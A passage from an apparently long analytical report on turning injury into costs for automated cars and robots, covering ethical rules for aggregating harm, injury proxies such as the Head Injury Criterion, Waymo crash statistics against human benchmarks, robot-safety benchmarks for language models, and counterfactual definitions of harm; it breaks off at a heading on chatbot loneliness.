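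The study's formulas also divide risk by the number of other road users, but not the penalty for straying from the route and speed. The collective planner therefore has the same problem with bystanders as the Munich planner.

Carmakers may be reluctant to sell a car that puts its passengers at more risk to protect strangers. Geisslinger and colleagues' 2021 paper cites a survey in which most people thought it most moral for cars to minimise total harm, but tended to prefer riding in one that protected its passengers above all else.

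### Many small harms against one grave harm

If a car must either kill one person or slightly injure many, any rule that adds up harm implies that enough slight injuries are worse than the death. Under the 2013 American severity weights, it takes 334 minor injuries (AIS 1) or ten serious ones (AIS 3) to outweigh one death.

In *Comparing Harms* (1997), the philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that enough mild headaches can outweigh a death, and compares this to how people already think about speed limits. A lower national speed limit would save lives, but most people do not think it wrong to keep a higher one for convenience.

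T. M. Scanlon rejects adding up harms in this way. *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) describes Jones, a technician trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt a football match that a huge audience is watching. Scanlon holds that the station must free Jones at once, however many viewers there are, because each viewer's complaint is trivial compared with his. Scanlon does allow the number of people to decide whom to help when the harms are equally serious, and he leaves open whether numbers might also count when one harm is only somewhat less serious than the other.

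Alex Voorhoeve takes a position between these in *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014). He argues that harms should be added up only if they are serious enough compared with the worst harm at stake. Many people each losing a leg might outweigh one death, but no number of headaches could.

The table shows whether a planner using the 2013 weights would choose one certain death or the outcome on the left under each view.

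| Alternative to one death | Norcross | Scanlon | Voorhoeve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two deaths | Accept the one death | Accept the one death | Accept the one death |
| Twelve AIS 3 injuries | Accept the death | Prevent the death, unless AIS 3 is close enough to death | Accept the death if AIS 3 is relevant to it |
| 400 AIS 1 injuries | Accept the death | Prevent the death | Prevent the death |

Voorhoeve's view matches many people's intuitions, but it is awkward to program because a planner's choice between two paths can depend on whether it also considers a third that it would never take. Suppose a harm counts only if it is at least a tenth as bad as the worst one at stake. Path A gives one person a harm of 1, path B gives 20 people 0.1 each, and path C gives 300 people 0.01 each. With all three paths available, the harms on C are too small to count, so the planner chooses C. Without A, the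 worst harm is 0.1, so the harms on C count. They total 3, against 2 for B, so the planner switches to B. Voorhoeve accepts this kind of dependence, but a planner that samples possible paths could choose B or C depending on whether its sample happened to include A.

The Munich planner contains a similar threshold, apparently by accident. Its average can never exceed the highest individual risk, and the worst-harm term is not divided by *N*. With the survey weights and γ set to 1, if collisions are certain, no number of people who each suffer a harm below about 0.39 can outweigh one person who suffers a harm of 1. At a harm of 0.5 each, nine people are enough to outweigh that person, whereas simple addition would need only three. The survey didn't test whether the public agrees with this, because none of its questions involved more than two people.

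In ordinary driving, the answer also depends on whether the planner compares risks or outcomes. If cars overtake cyclists 127 million times, each time saving a passenger 20 seconds at the 1 in 127 million risk of death that Goodall's figures allow, the passengers save about 80 years in total and, on average, one cyclist dies. Norcross could accept this exchange if the total benefit were large enough. Someone who compares outcomes one person at a time would reject it, because a death is worse than any one passenger's loss of 20 seconds. The same reasoning would rule out nearly all driving for convenience.

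A follower of Scanlon or Voorhoeve can avoid that conclusion by comparing what each person stands to gain or lose before the outcome is known. A risk of 1 in 127 million is small enough to weigh against 20 seconds. According to Geisslinger and colleagues' 2021 paper, the German ethics commission on automated driving makes a related distinction. It forbids sacrificing innocent people to save others, but lets designers minimise the number of victims when the harms are only probabilities and nobody yet knows who the victims will be.

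Comparing people's risks beforehand is fair only if the comparison includes all the risks each person faces. Someone whom cars overtake ten times a day, 300 days a year, for 40 years is overtaken 120,000 times. If each manoeuvre carries a 1 in 127 million chance of killing them, their chance of dying in one of them is about 1 in 1,000. A planner that considers one manoeuvre at a time would not account for the risk it repeatedly imposes on the same people.

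### Helmets and small cars

In Goodall's case of the two motorcyclists, suppose a collision would cause a harm of 0.3 to the rider with a helmet and 0.6 to the rider without one. The average, equality and worst-harm rules would all have the car hit the rider with the helmet. The responsibility rule could reverse this if going without a helmet gave that rider a share of responsibility above 0.5, but the car would then be steering at someone as a penalty for not wearing a helmet. It seems better to leave helmets out of the choice between riders, as the Munich harm model does. A car could still give every rider the space that a rider without a helmet would need.

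Leaving out a vehicle's mass is harder because mass has a large effect on injury. Goodall's other example is the patented car that keeps closer to a small car than to a truck. To see how mass affects the total, suppose a 1,500 kg automated car could collide head-on with either a 15,000 kg truck or a 1,000 kg car, at a closing speed of 40 mph and with one person in each vehicle. Wang's frontal curve, which was not fitted to truck drivers, gives these rough risks of serious injury.

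| Collision with | Person in the automated car | Person in the other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 25.3% | 0.2% | 25.5% |
| Small car | 1.2% | 4.4% | 5.6% |

A planner that minimised total risk would choose to risk hitting the small car rather than the truck, even if that made a collision four times as likely. Nearly all the benefit would go to its own passenger, and the person in the small car would bear most of the remaining risk. The small responsibility share that the Munich planner gives heavy vehicles would not change this choice. If the two collisions were equally likely, the planner would have to discount its own passenger's risk by more than four-fifths to choose the truck.

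Minimising total risk prevents injuries, so it would be wrong to reject it just because the benefit is uneven. But it would also encourage people to buy heavier vehicles, which are more dangerous to everyone else. A designer could limit the unfairness by capping the extra risk a car may shift onto any one person to benefit its own passenger. Regulators could also check which groups the whole fleet injures, since the bias may be too small to see in a single manoeuvre.

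Regulating this kind of shift has a precedent. The 2021 paper by Geisslinger and colleagues notes that the European Union prohibited bull bars, the metal frames on the front of some vehicles, because they increased the risk to vulnerable road users. The paper warns that regulating a planner's decisions is much more complex than banning hardware.

### Age and sex

Accounting for age can lead a planner to protect either the older or the younger of two pedestrians, depending on why its designers included age. At 40 km/h, Monfort and Mueller's formula gives a 30-year-old pedestrian a 25% risk of serious injury and a 70-year-old a 52% risk. If a planner had to hit one of them and minimised serious injuries, it would hit the 30-year-old. If it instead multiplied each risk by the person's remaining years of life, assumed to be 50 for the younger and 15 for the older, it would get 12.5 and 7.8 and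 hit the 70-year-old.

The German ethics code does not allow such decisions to be based on age. Geisslinger and colleagues object to counting years of life because it would systematically favour young and healthy people. Designers have little reason to include sex as a factor, based on the pedestrian crash data.

A planner that ignores age is less safe for older people, because a speed limit taken from the average curve is too fast near a 70-year-old. Designers could instead use the curve for a 70-year-old to set the speed near all pedestrians, or on streets where many older people walk. The car would not need to guess anyone's age or choose between an older and a younger person, and the burden would fall mainly on its passengers, whose journeys would take longer.

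## Testing whether the number still tracks injury

Even with sensible weights and a fair rule for combining people's risks, a planner will hurt people if the quantity it minimises no longer tracks injury. Speed, force, energy and delta-v are all proxies for injury, and each can fail to predict it in several ways.

### A measure outside its range

The *Head Injury Criterion*, or HIC, turns the motion of a head during an impact into one number:

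HIC = max {(*t*₂ − *t*₁) × *ā*^2.5}

Here *ā* is the head's average acceleration between times *t*₁ and *t*₂, in multiples of gravity (g). The score is the highest result from any time window up to a set length, often 36 milliseconds. An acceleration of 50 g for 10 milliseconds gives a score of 177. Doubling the duration would double that score, and doubling the acceleration would multiply it by 5.7.

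Crash tests on cars usually start at about 10 metres per second, and the criterion is mainly meant to separate life-threatening head injuries from lesser ones. Robot arms seldom exceed 2 metres per second. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) examined the criterion at these lower speeds, using DLR's collisions between robots and dummy heads. Even a 2,350 kg robot moving at 3.7 metres per second scored only 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of an injury of AIS 3 or worse under the car industry's conversion.

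Above a certain mass, making the robot heavier hardly raises the score, because being hit by a very heavy robot at 2 metres per second is much like walking briskly into a wall.

The same collisions produced forces of thousands of newtons, enough to break bones in the face. In simulations, a heavy robot could break most facial bones at 0.5 to 1 metre per second, although the forehead withstood about 2 metres per second. Haddadin and colleagues made cautious assumptions, so the true speeds may be higher. These impacts probably do rarely threaten life, as the criterion indicated, but it could not distinguish a broken jaw from a harmless bump. Haddadin and colleagues recommend contact force as the better measure for fractures.

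They also criticised the robot standard of the time, which limited speed to 0.25 metres per second, as far too strict. It was far too strict for preventing fractures in a free impact. But the later pain-based limit for a trapped hand is even lower, at 0.16 metres per second, so nobody can judge a limit without knowing which injury it should prevent.

### The same energy through a pad and an edge

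A proxy can also omit a cause of injury. Suppose a gripper delivers 1 J through a pad that touches 2 cm² of skin, then 1 J through a metal edge that touches 0.1 cm². The pad delivers 0.5 J/cm² and the edge delivers 10 J/cm². A controller that measures only total energy treats the two contacts as equal, although an edge began to injure pig tissue at 0.78 J.

Haddadin and colleagues exclude sharp surfaces from their finding about heavy robots, and suggest energy per unit of area as a measure for cuts.

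Engineers can look for a missing cause of injury by holding the proxy constant and varying one other variable, such as the tool's shape or the angle of contact. If the injury changes, the controller needs that variable as well.

### Injury after the first impact

A robot arm may keep pushing after the first peak in force, and a limit on the first impact does not cover the crushing that follows. According to Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues in *Safe Robot Reflexes*, this crushing causes most real injuries from robots, and especially deaths.

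Suppose an arm with an effective mass of 10 kg traps a person's head while moving at 0.1 metres per second. The arm has 0.05 J of kinetic energy. Haddadin and colleagues give the upper jaw a stiffness of 100,000 N/m and a breaking force of 660 N, so it would absorb about 2.2 J before breaking. To break the jaw, the motors would have to supply 98% of that energy, and the seemingly safe approach speed would not prevent this. The HIC would stay close to zero throughout because the head barely accelerates.

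Even a light arm can push hard enough to break a jaw when it is almost straight, because a small torque at the elbow then produces a very large force at the hand. In the DLR analysis, a rigid arm could break the jaw while still more than 27 cm short of full extension. When software reacted once the contact force reached 10% of the arm's maximum, the dangerous range shrank to about 2 cm. In a full simulation of DLR's own arm with a more sensitive setting, the force stayed below the jaw's breaking force even within that range.

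Vorndamme and colleagues point out that a rapid stop is the only standardised reaction to a collision, and that it can leave a person clamped. They designed ten reactions and a procedure for testing which are safe in a given situation. Each reaction must keep several measured quantities within limits that cover hazards such as clamping, cutting and a second collision, so a reaction with a low first peak still fails if it crushes the person afterwards.

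### A wrong reading of events

In October 2023 a vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, that the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian and probably injured them further. Cruise ended driverless operation that month.

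A planner could cause this kind of injury even with a perfect injury risk curve if its software misread the collision. After a minor knock, pulling over is usually sensible because another car might hit one stopped in the lane, but if a person is under the car, any movement is dangerous.

Suppose the software estimates a 5% chance that a person is under the vehicle, and pulling over would have a 50% chance of seriously injuring them. Pulling over then carries a 2.5% risk of serious injury. If staying put carries a 0.05% risk from following traffic, pulling over is 50 times worse. It is better only if the chance of a person underneath is below 0.1%. Software that keeps only its most likely interpretation would treat the 5% as zero and pull over.

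Engineers can test whether the software interprets collisions correctly by replaying recorded and staged ones and comparing its interpretation with what happened. Injury statistics may not reveal these errors. If one vehicle has already seriously injured a pedestrian, a count of serious-injury crashes would be the same whether a second car stopped at once or dragged them.

### The wrong body

The Hybrid III, the standard dummy for frontal crash tests, which DLR also used, has the height and weight of an average man. Its results do not transfer simply to a smaller person, because some measures of injury rise with smaller body size and others fall.

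In the spring model, when a robot is much heavier than the head it hits, the peak force is proportional to the square root of the head's mass, and the peak acceleration is inversely proportional to it. For a head that is a third lighter but equally stiff, the force is 18% lower and the HIC about 36% higher. A designer would therefore conclude that the smaller person was safer if they used force, but less safe if they used the HIC. Neither measure gives the level at which the smaller skull breaks. Haddadin and colleagues warn that their cadaver data on bone strength do not apply to children or elderly people.

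Children are also missing from the pedestrian curves, but automated cars encounter them. The US National Transportation Safety Board is investigating a crash in which a Waymo car struck a 9-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. Designers need a wider margin for any group that is absent from the data.

### Why minimising a proxy exposes its gaps

A proxy that predicts injury well in recorded crashes can fail once a planner starts to minimise it. One reason is that the planner tends to choose paths whose risk is underestimated, even when the errors are random. Suppose 100 candidate paths each carry a true risk of 10 in a million, and the planner's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 3 in a million. The 100 estimates would average close to 10 in a million, so checking them all would reveal no bias. But the planner takes the path with the lowest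 estimate, which will typically be about 2.5 in a million, a quarter of the true risk.

Minimising a proxy can also break its link to injury. Suppose every gripper in a factory has a pad, and the grippers with less kinetic energy hurt people less. That pattern holds only while the padding stays the same. A designer who has to reduce energy might remove a pad. If the bare gripper has an effective mass of 2 kg and the pad adds 0.2 kg, removing the pad lowers the energy at 1 metre per second from 1.1 J to 1.0 J but exposes the metal edge underneath.

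Robot designers have had a similar problem with springy joints, which are meant to protect people. Two research groups that proposed such joints were also the first to apply the HIC to robots. Both entered acceleration in metres per second squared instead of g, which makes the score about 300 times too high. When Haddadin and colleagues simulated an arm that was already slightly flexible, making its joints softer left the score unchanged at 28.8, because the impact was over before the joints could respond. The springs can also store and release energy, moving the arm faster than its motors alone could. A springy arm at top speed may therefore be more dangerous than a stiff one.

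Designers can guard against this by keeping at least one measure of injury that the planner does not minimise. For example, a car that minimised only the collisions in which it struck something might brake so sharply that other drivers ran into it. Teoh and colleagues looked at both kinds of collision and found that, per mile, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is uncertain, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often, but there is no sign that the cars reduced one kind of crash by increasing the other.

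### Checking predictions against injuries

The most direct test of a harm term is to compare the total number of injuries it predicts with the number that occur. If 1,000 collisions have an average predicted risk of serious injury of 2%, about 20 people should be seriously injured. If 40 are, the 95% interval for the true average number of injuries runs from about 29 to 54, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The designers should then find out which speeds, vehicles or people account for the excess.

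Comparing a fleet's injuries per mile with those of human drivers tests the whole car. This comparison matters more to the public, but it does not show that the harm term is right, because a car that rarely crashes will injure few people even if its harm term ranks injuries badly.

The comparison needs mileage as well as crash reports, and Teoh and colleagues note that companies other than Waymo publish little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage by comparing only the mix of crash types, across every company that reports to NHTSA. The mix can show which types of crash automation has reduced least, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still have a very high crash rate.

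### Waymo's injuries per mile

Waymo has published data on 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas and counts crashes regardless of fault. The table gives the results with 95% intervals, which were calculated from the counts by the exact Poisson method, with the human benchmark treated as known.

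| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84–97% |
| An injured cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |
| An injured motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 63–92% |

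The difference in the first row appears as 841 injuries in the headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. It is actually a count of crashes, each of which may injure several people.

Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than expected (15 instead of 404), but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 instead of 169). Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of its injury crashes.

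"Serious" here means that a police officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death, which is a rougher measure than a hospital's MAIS score. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category if it cannot get the police report in time. These omissions could matter because there are so few cases that three more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

### Objections to the benchmark

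The choice of human benchmark has a large effect on the comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27. Waymo raises the police figures by nearly half because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and dangerous. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and is not corrected for unreported crashes.

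Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below the IIHS figure for human drivers, compared with the reported reduction of 90%. The IIHS comparison understates the reduction because Waymo's count includes alleged injuries that no police officer recorded. Weighting by district is also right in principle, but much of the reported reduction in San Francisco depends on this weighting and the correction for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the reduction across all five cities would be 74% instead of 82%.

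To handle unreported crashes, the IIHS researchers instead read descriptions of 977 incidents involving automated cars from 2021 to 2024 and kept those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%). The injury crash rate was 81% lower. These judgements are subjective, but two methods with such different weaknesses are unlikely to both show a large reduction by chance.

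The smaller groups in the IIHS data provide little evidence. Crashes with cyclists were 19% more frequent than for human drivers, but that estimate rests on only three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% fewer to 269% more. Waymo's later, larger dataset provides much better evidence on cyclists.

Another objection is that Teoh and colleagues found 31 of the 64 cars empty, so fewer people were there to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which airbags fire have fallen as much as crashes that injure people. The large reduction in pedestrian injuries supports this reply, because having no one in the car does not protect pedestrians.

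The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers and people in old cars. It is the right comparison for testing whether the fleet is safer than today's traffic, but not whether it drives as well as a careful person in a new car. An insurance study that Waymo cites partly addresses the second question by including a comparison with newer cars. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

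Neither comparison covers freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance. The results therefore cannot support a claim about driving in general. The benchmarks also don't account for time of day, though this may make Waymo look worse, since 41% of its crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

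Mismatched units can also distort a comparison. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a human baseline of about 2.1 crashes per million miles. That baseline counts crashes, but a fleet's own records count each of its vehicles that crashes, and an average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would therefore appear to have a crash rate almost twice the baseline.

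Finally, the crash counts come from the companies' own reports. NHTSA requires these reports and can investigate them, and Waymo publishes the case numbers so others can check its totals. But NHTSA reached a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash in which its car dragged the pedestrian.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths are too rare to analyze in the same way. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles.

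To claim with 95% confidence that its cars have a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers, a company needs enough miles for the upper end of its confidence interval to fall below the human rate. The more fatal crashes its cars have, the more miles it needs.

| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Number expected from human drivers | Miles needed | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | 170 million | 100% |
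| 1 | 5.6 | 250 million | 82% |
| 3 | 8.8 | 400 million | 66% |
| 8 | 15.8 | 710 million | 49% |
| 77 | 96.2 | 4.4 billion | 20% |

At 271 million miles, a fleet could make the claim only if it had no more than one fatal crash. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles, and it does not report deaths separately. Its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so it had at most three fatal crashes, apart from any whose police reports are still pending. With three, it would need about 400 million miles to make the claim.

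*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives a national rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022. Using that rate as the benchmark would make every distance in the table about two-thirds longer, but it includes freeways, so it suits Waymo's city driving less well.

Between March and June 2026, Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly 50 million miles. At that pace, starting from zero, it would take about three and a half years to reach 710 million miles and more than 20 years to reach 4.4 billion. The software would change many times in that time, so the result would average old and new versions.

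Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is a reason to expect fewer deaths, but the simulation covers only crashes that human drivers had, and an automated car may cause others.

### Checks and signs of failure

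| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Compare the machine's speeds, masses and shapes with those in the original injury tests | The machine works outside the tested range, or almost every score is close to zero |
| Hold the proxy constant and vary the tool, the angle or the padding | The injury changes but the score does not |
| Follow each test collision until the person is free | The force rises again after the first peak, or the machine stops while still pressing |
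| Replay collisions and compare the software's interpretation with what happened | The software discards a dangerous interpretation that is still reasonably likely |
| Compare predicted with recorded injuries by age, sex and body size | One group has more injuries than predicted, or does not appear in the data |
| Score the chosen motions on a measure that the planner does not minimise | The planner's own score improves while the other stays the same or gets worse |
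| Compare injuries per mile with those of matched human drivers | The interval includes the human rate, or the benefit disappears under another reasonable benchmark |

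## Using measured harm in the objectives of other AI systems

Robots and cars meet four conditions that make it possible to turn injuries into limits and costs. The machine can measure the cause of an injury, such as a speed, a mass or a shape, before the injury happens. Experiments and crash records relate that cause to injury. Doctors and engineers broadly agree on a scale for injury severity, such as the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS). Hospitals, police forces and insurers later produce records that can prove injury predictions wrong.

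Even these machines meet the conditions imperfectly, since pain trials give different pressure values and severity scales assign different weights. Other AI systems can also hurt people, for example by recommending the wrong treatment or leaving a user lonelier, and some of them fail several of the conditions.

### Hospital reports as a test for robots

Some robots now take instructions from a language model, which plans the task and passes each step to the software that moves the joints. The model may recognise dangers that a force sensor cannot detect, such as a robot handing hot coffee to a child. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests how well models recognise this kind of danger.

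Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, built the first version partly from a national injury database that collects reports from about 100 American hospitals with emergency departments. They used a language model to turn 338,265 cases from 2023 into short scenes with good and bad instructions. In one scene, a 68-year-old woman fetches a chair to reach a high shelf, and the instruction is to stand on the very edge of the chair. The model under test must decide whether the instruction is undesirable.

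Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) asked more specific questions in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*. For each of 319 written scenes, a model chooses the most likely kind of injury and its severity, then judges how a proposed action would change the danger. Five people labelled each scene, and the researchers dropped scenes on which the labellers disagreed too much. The benchmark also has 287 short videos and 164 images. In the images, a model must point to objects that a robot can handle within stated limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg.

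| Task | Leading models, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the most likely kind of injury in a written scene | 92.3% correct on average |
| Judge whether that injury would be severe | 88.7% on average |
| Judge how an action changes the danger | 74% |
| Judge the severity of the injury after the action | 66% |
| Point only to objects within the robot's limits | Violations in at least 38.6% of cases |

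Timing was also a weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates of the last moment at which a robot could prevent the injury were off by an average of 0.75 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1.36 metres per second, the speed the ISO formula gives for a free hand, travels about a metre.

Models have improved since then. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) reports gains over Gemini 3.0 Flash of 6% on text and 10% on video in perceiving injury risks. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the next model outperformed its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and had it resume work once the area was clear.

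Google DeepMind released another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, with that model in July 2026. Parada (2026) explains in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that the test measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when unsure. Google DeepMind's *Evals* adds that the test covers protective stops after a hardware fault or when a person gets too close.

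### Naming a danger and pricing it

Even a model with a perfect score on the injury questions would not give a planner a cost for injury, because the questions don't cover how likely the injury is. The hospital reports don't provide that probability either, because they include people who fell off chairs but not people who stood on chairs and climbed down safely. Crash researchers can partly fill a similar gap with national statistics, but nobody counts how often people stand on chairs.

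Both versions of the benchmark also rebalance the cases so that common injuries do not crowd out rare ones. This makes the test better, but it removes some of the information the reports did contain about how often each injury happens.

The severity classes are too coarse to serve as weights. If "severe" covered everything from AIS 3 to AIS 5, the 2013 American weights for injuries in that class would range from 0.105 to 0.593 of a death. Dropping the scenes on which people disagreed makes the labels more reliable but also removes some of the borderline cases where a weight would matter most.

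Sermanet and colleagues generate a *constitution*, a list of written rules that goes into the model's instructions, instead of assigning costs to harms. With the best constitution, a model's answers matched human judgements 84.3% of the time. People can read and edit such rules, which is an advantage over a table of costs, but the rules can be vague. One rule is "I should avoid swinging my arm at high speed near any person." It doesn't define "high speed", and a speed that is acceptable near a free hand can be more than eight times the limit for a trapped one.

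*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) replaces such wording with numbers. One of its rules holds a robot to 30% speed when a person is within a metre. This removes the ambiguity, but the number still needs a basis. If 30% means a share of top speed, an arm with a top speed of 2 metres per second could still move at 0.6 metres per second, nearly four times the limit for a trapped hand.

A language model could identify a screwdriver in a robot's gripper and select the injury curve for that tool. Haddadin's motion supervisor would then use the curve to set the robot's speed.

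For now, a good benchmark score can't replace a measured limit. *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind's documentation for the newer model, tells developers not to use the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it doesn't certify a whole system or address what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

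### Harm compared with what would have happened

Sermanet and colleagues also have a language model look for cases where a rule gives a bad result, then amend the rule. For example, Asimov's First Law, that a robot may not injure a human being, could stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery. The amended law tells the robot to minimise harm, so the robot needs a way to measure how much harm an operation does.

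Identifying the harm a robot arm causes is simple. If the gripper had not hit the worker's hand, the hand would have been fine, so the injury is the harm. This is harder in medicine, because the patient is already ill and a death after treatment may be due to the disease.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) illustrates the difference with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%.

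| Per 100 patients | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | – | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | – | 0 | 10 |

Software that looked only at survival would rate the treatments equally, although Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1. Their definition of harm explains why. It compares the person's *utility*, a number for how well off they are, with what it would have been under a default action, here no treatment:

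*h* = average of max(0, *U*_default − *U*_actual)

The average runs over what might have happened under the default. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. To make software avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from its objective:

*V* = *U* − *λh*

The constant *λ* sets how much extra weight harm gets. If *λ* is zero, the software rates the treatments equally, and at any positive value it chooses Treatment 1.

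Richens and colleagues also applied the method to a model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with *λ* at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A somewhat lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the average benefit by only 2%. But harm here means only that a patient's symptoms are worse than they would have been without the drug. The calculation leaves out side effects, which are often the reason for keeping a dose low.

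### A default outcome instead of a default action

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object to using a default action. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default, the doctor has done no harm, which seems wrong.

They use a default level of utility instead. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

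- The person ends up below the default.
- The action, rather than some available alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one.

The default separates harm from a failure to help. If someone decides not to give a friend a set of golf clubs, the friend is worse off than if they had received them, but the friend had no reason to expect the gift, so the decision counts as a failure to help rather than a harm.

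In one of their examples, an automated car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its own driver, Bob. If the car's only other option was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, because hitting the stationary car would have injured him more. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If he is right, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle the dispute.

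Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, turn the definition into an amount. If *u* is the person's actual utility, *u*′ the utility under an alternative and *d* the default, then:

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u*′) − *u*)

If there are several alternatives, the method uses the one that gives the largest harm. If full recovery is the default, the expected harm in the two-treatment example is 0.16 for Treatment 1 and 0.2 for Treatment 2. Treatment 1 now does harm because Treatment 2 would have saved 16 of the 20 patients who die.

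Beckers and colleagues criticise Richens's choice of default because, under it, a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody. This is a serious problem for software that only minimises harm, but less serious for the objective Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts survival. That objective always ranks Treatment 1 above no treatment, and ranks no treatment above Treatment 2 only if *λ* is above 3.

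### Medication or surgery

Maximising expected benefit and limiting harm can lead to opposite choices. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable but not cured, with a utility of 0.5. Surgery either cures the patient, with a utility of 1, or kills them, with a utility of 0. Suppose the chance of death is 5%.

| | Medication | Surgery | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
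| Expected utility | 0.5 | 0.95 | Surgery |
| Expected harm, if the default is the patient's present state (0.5) | 0 | 0.025 | Medication |
| Expected harm, if the default is full health (1) | 0.475 | 0.025 | Surgery |

(For the last row, Beckers and colleagues compare each outcome with the default alone, which gives 0.5 and 0.05 and leads to the same choice.)

A patient who has lived comfortably on the medication for years might reasonably take their present state as the default and refuse the operation. But software that only minimised harm would reject surgery even if it killed just one patient in a million, because its objective would give no credit for making the patient better off than the default. With Richens's objective and medication as the default action, the software would choose surgery unless the weight on harm, *λ*, were above 18. A designer who wants to limit harm therefore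 also needs to include benefit in the objective, and must justify both the default and the weight.

### Weighting and adding harms

To deal with uncertainty, Beckers and colleagues multiply each possible harm by its probability, after adjusting the probability to reflect how people treat it. In their example, a passenger in a driverless car has a 1 in a million chance of dying on a trip at the speed limit, and half that chance at 80% of the limit. The trip has a utility of 1 at the limit and 0.9 at the lower speed, and death has a utility of minus a million. Expected utility is then about 0 at the limit and 0.4 at the lower speed, but most people would prefer the faster car. Beckers and colleagues reproduce this preference by treating a probability of 1 in 2 million as zero.

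This would be a dangerous rule for a fleet, though it may describe how passengers think. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would kill about 1,000 people and the slower ones about 500. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers have to weigh how people treat small risks against how they should treat them.

To combine harms across people, they add them up and then apply a fixed penalty if an identifiable group suffers much more than average. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a city of 100,000, an average of 0.01 per person. If all 1,000 live in one neighbourhood of 2,000, the average there is 0.5, which is 0.49 above the city average. The penalty would apply if the designer had listed that neighbourhood in advance and set the permitted gap below 0.49.

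This could catch a bias like the one against people in small cars, which adding up harms would miss. But the penalty is fixed, so once a policy has incurred it, shifting more harm onto the same group adds no further penalty.

### Loneliness and dependence on a chatbot

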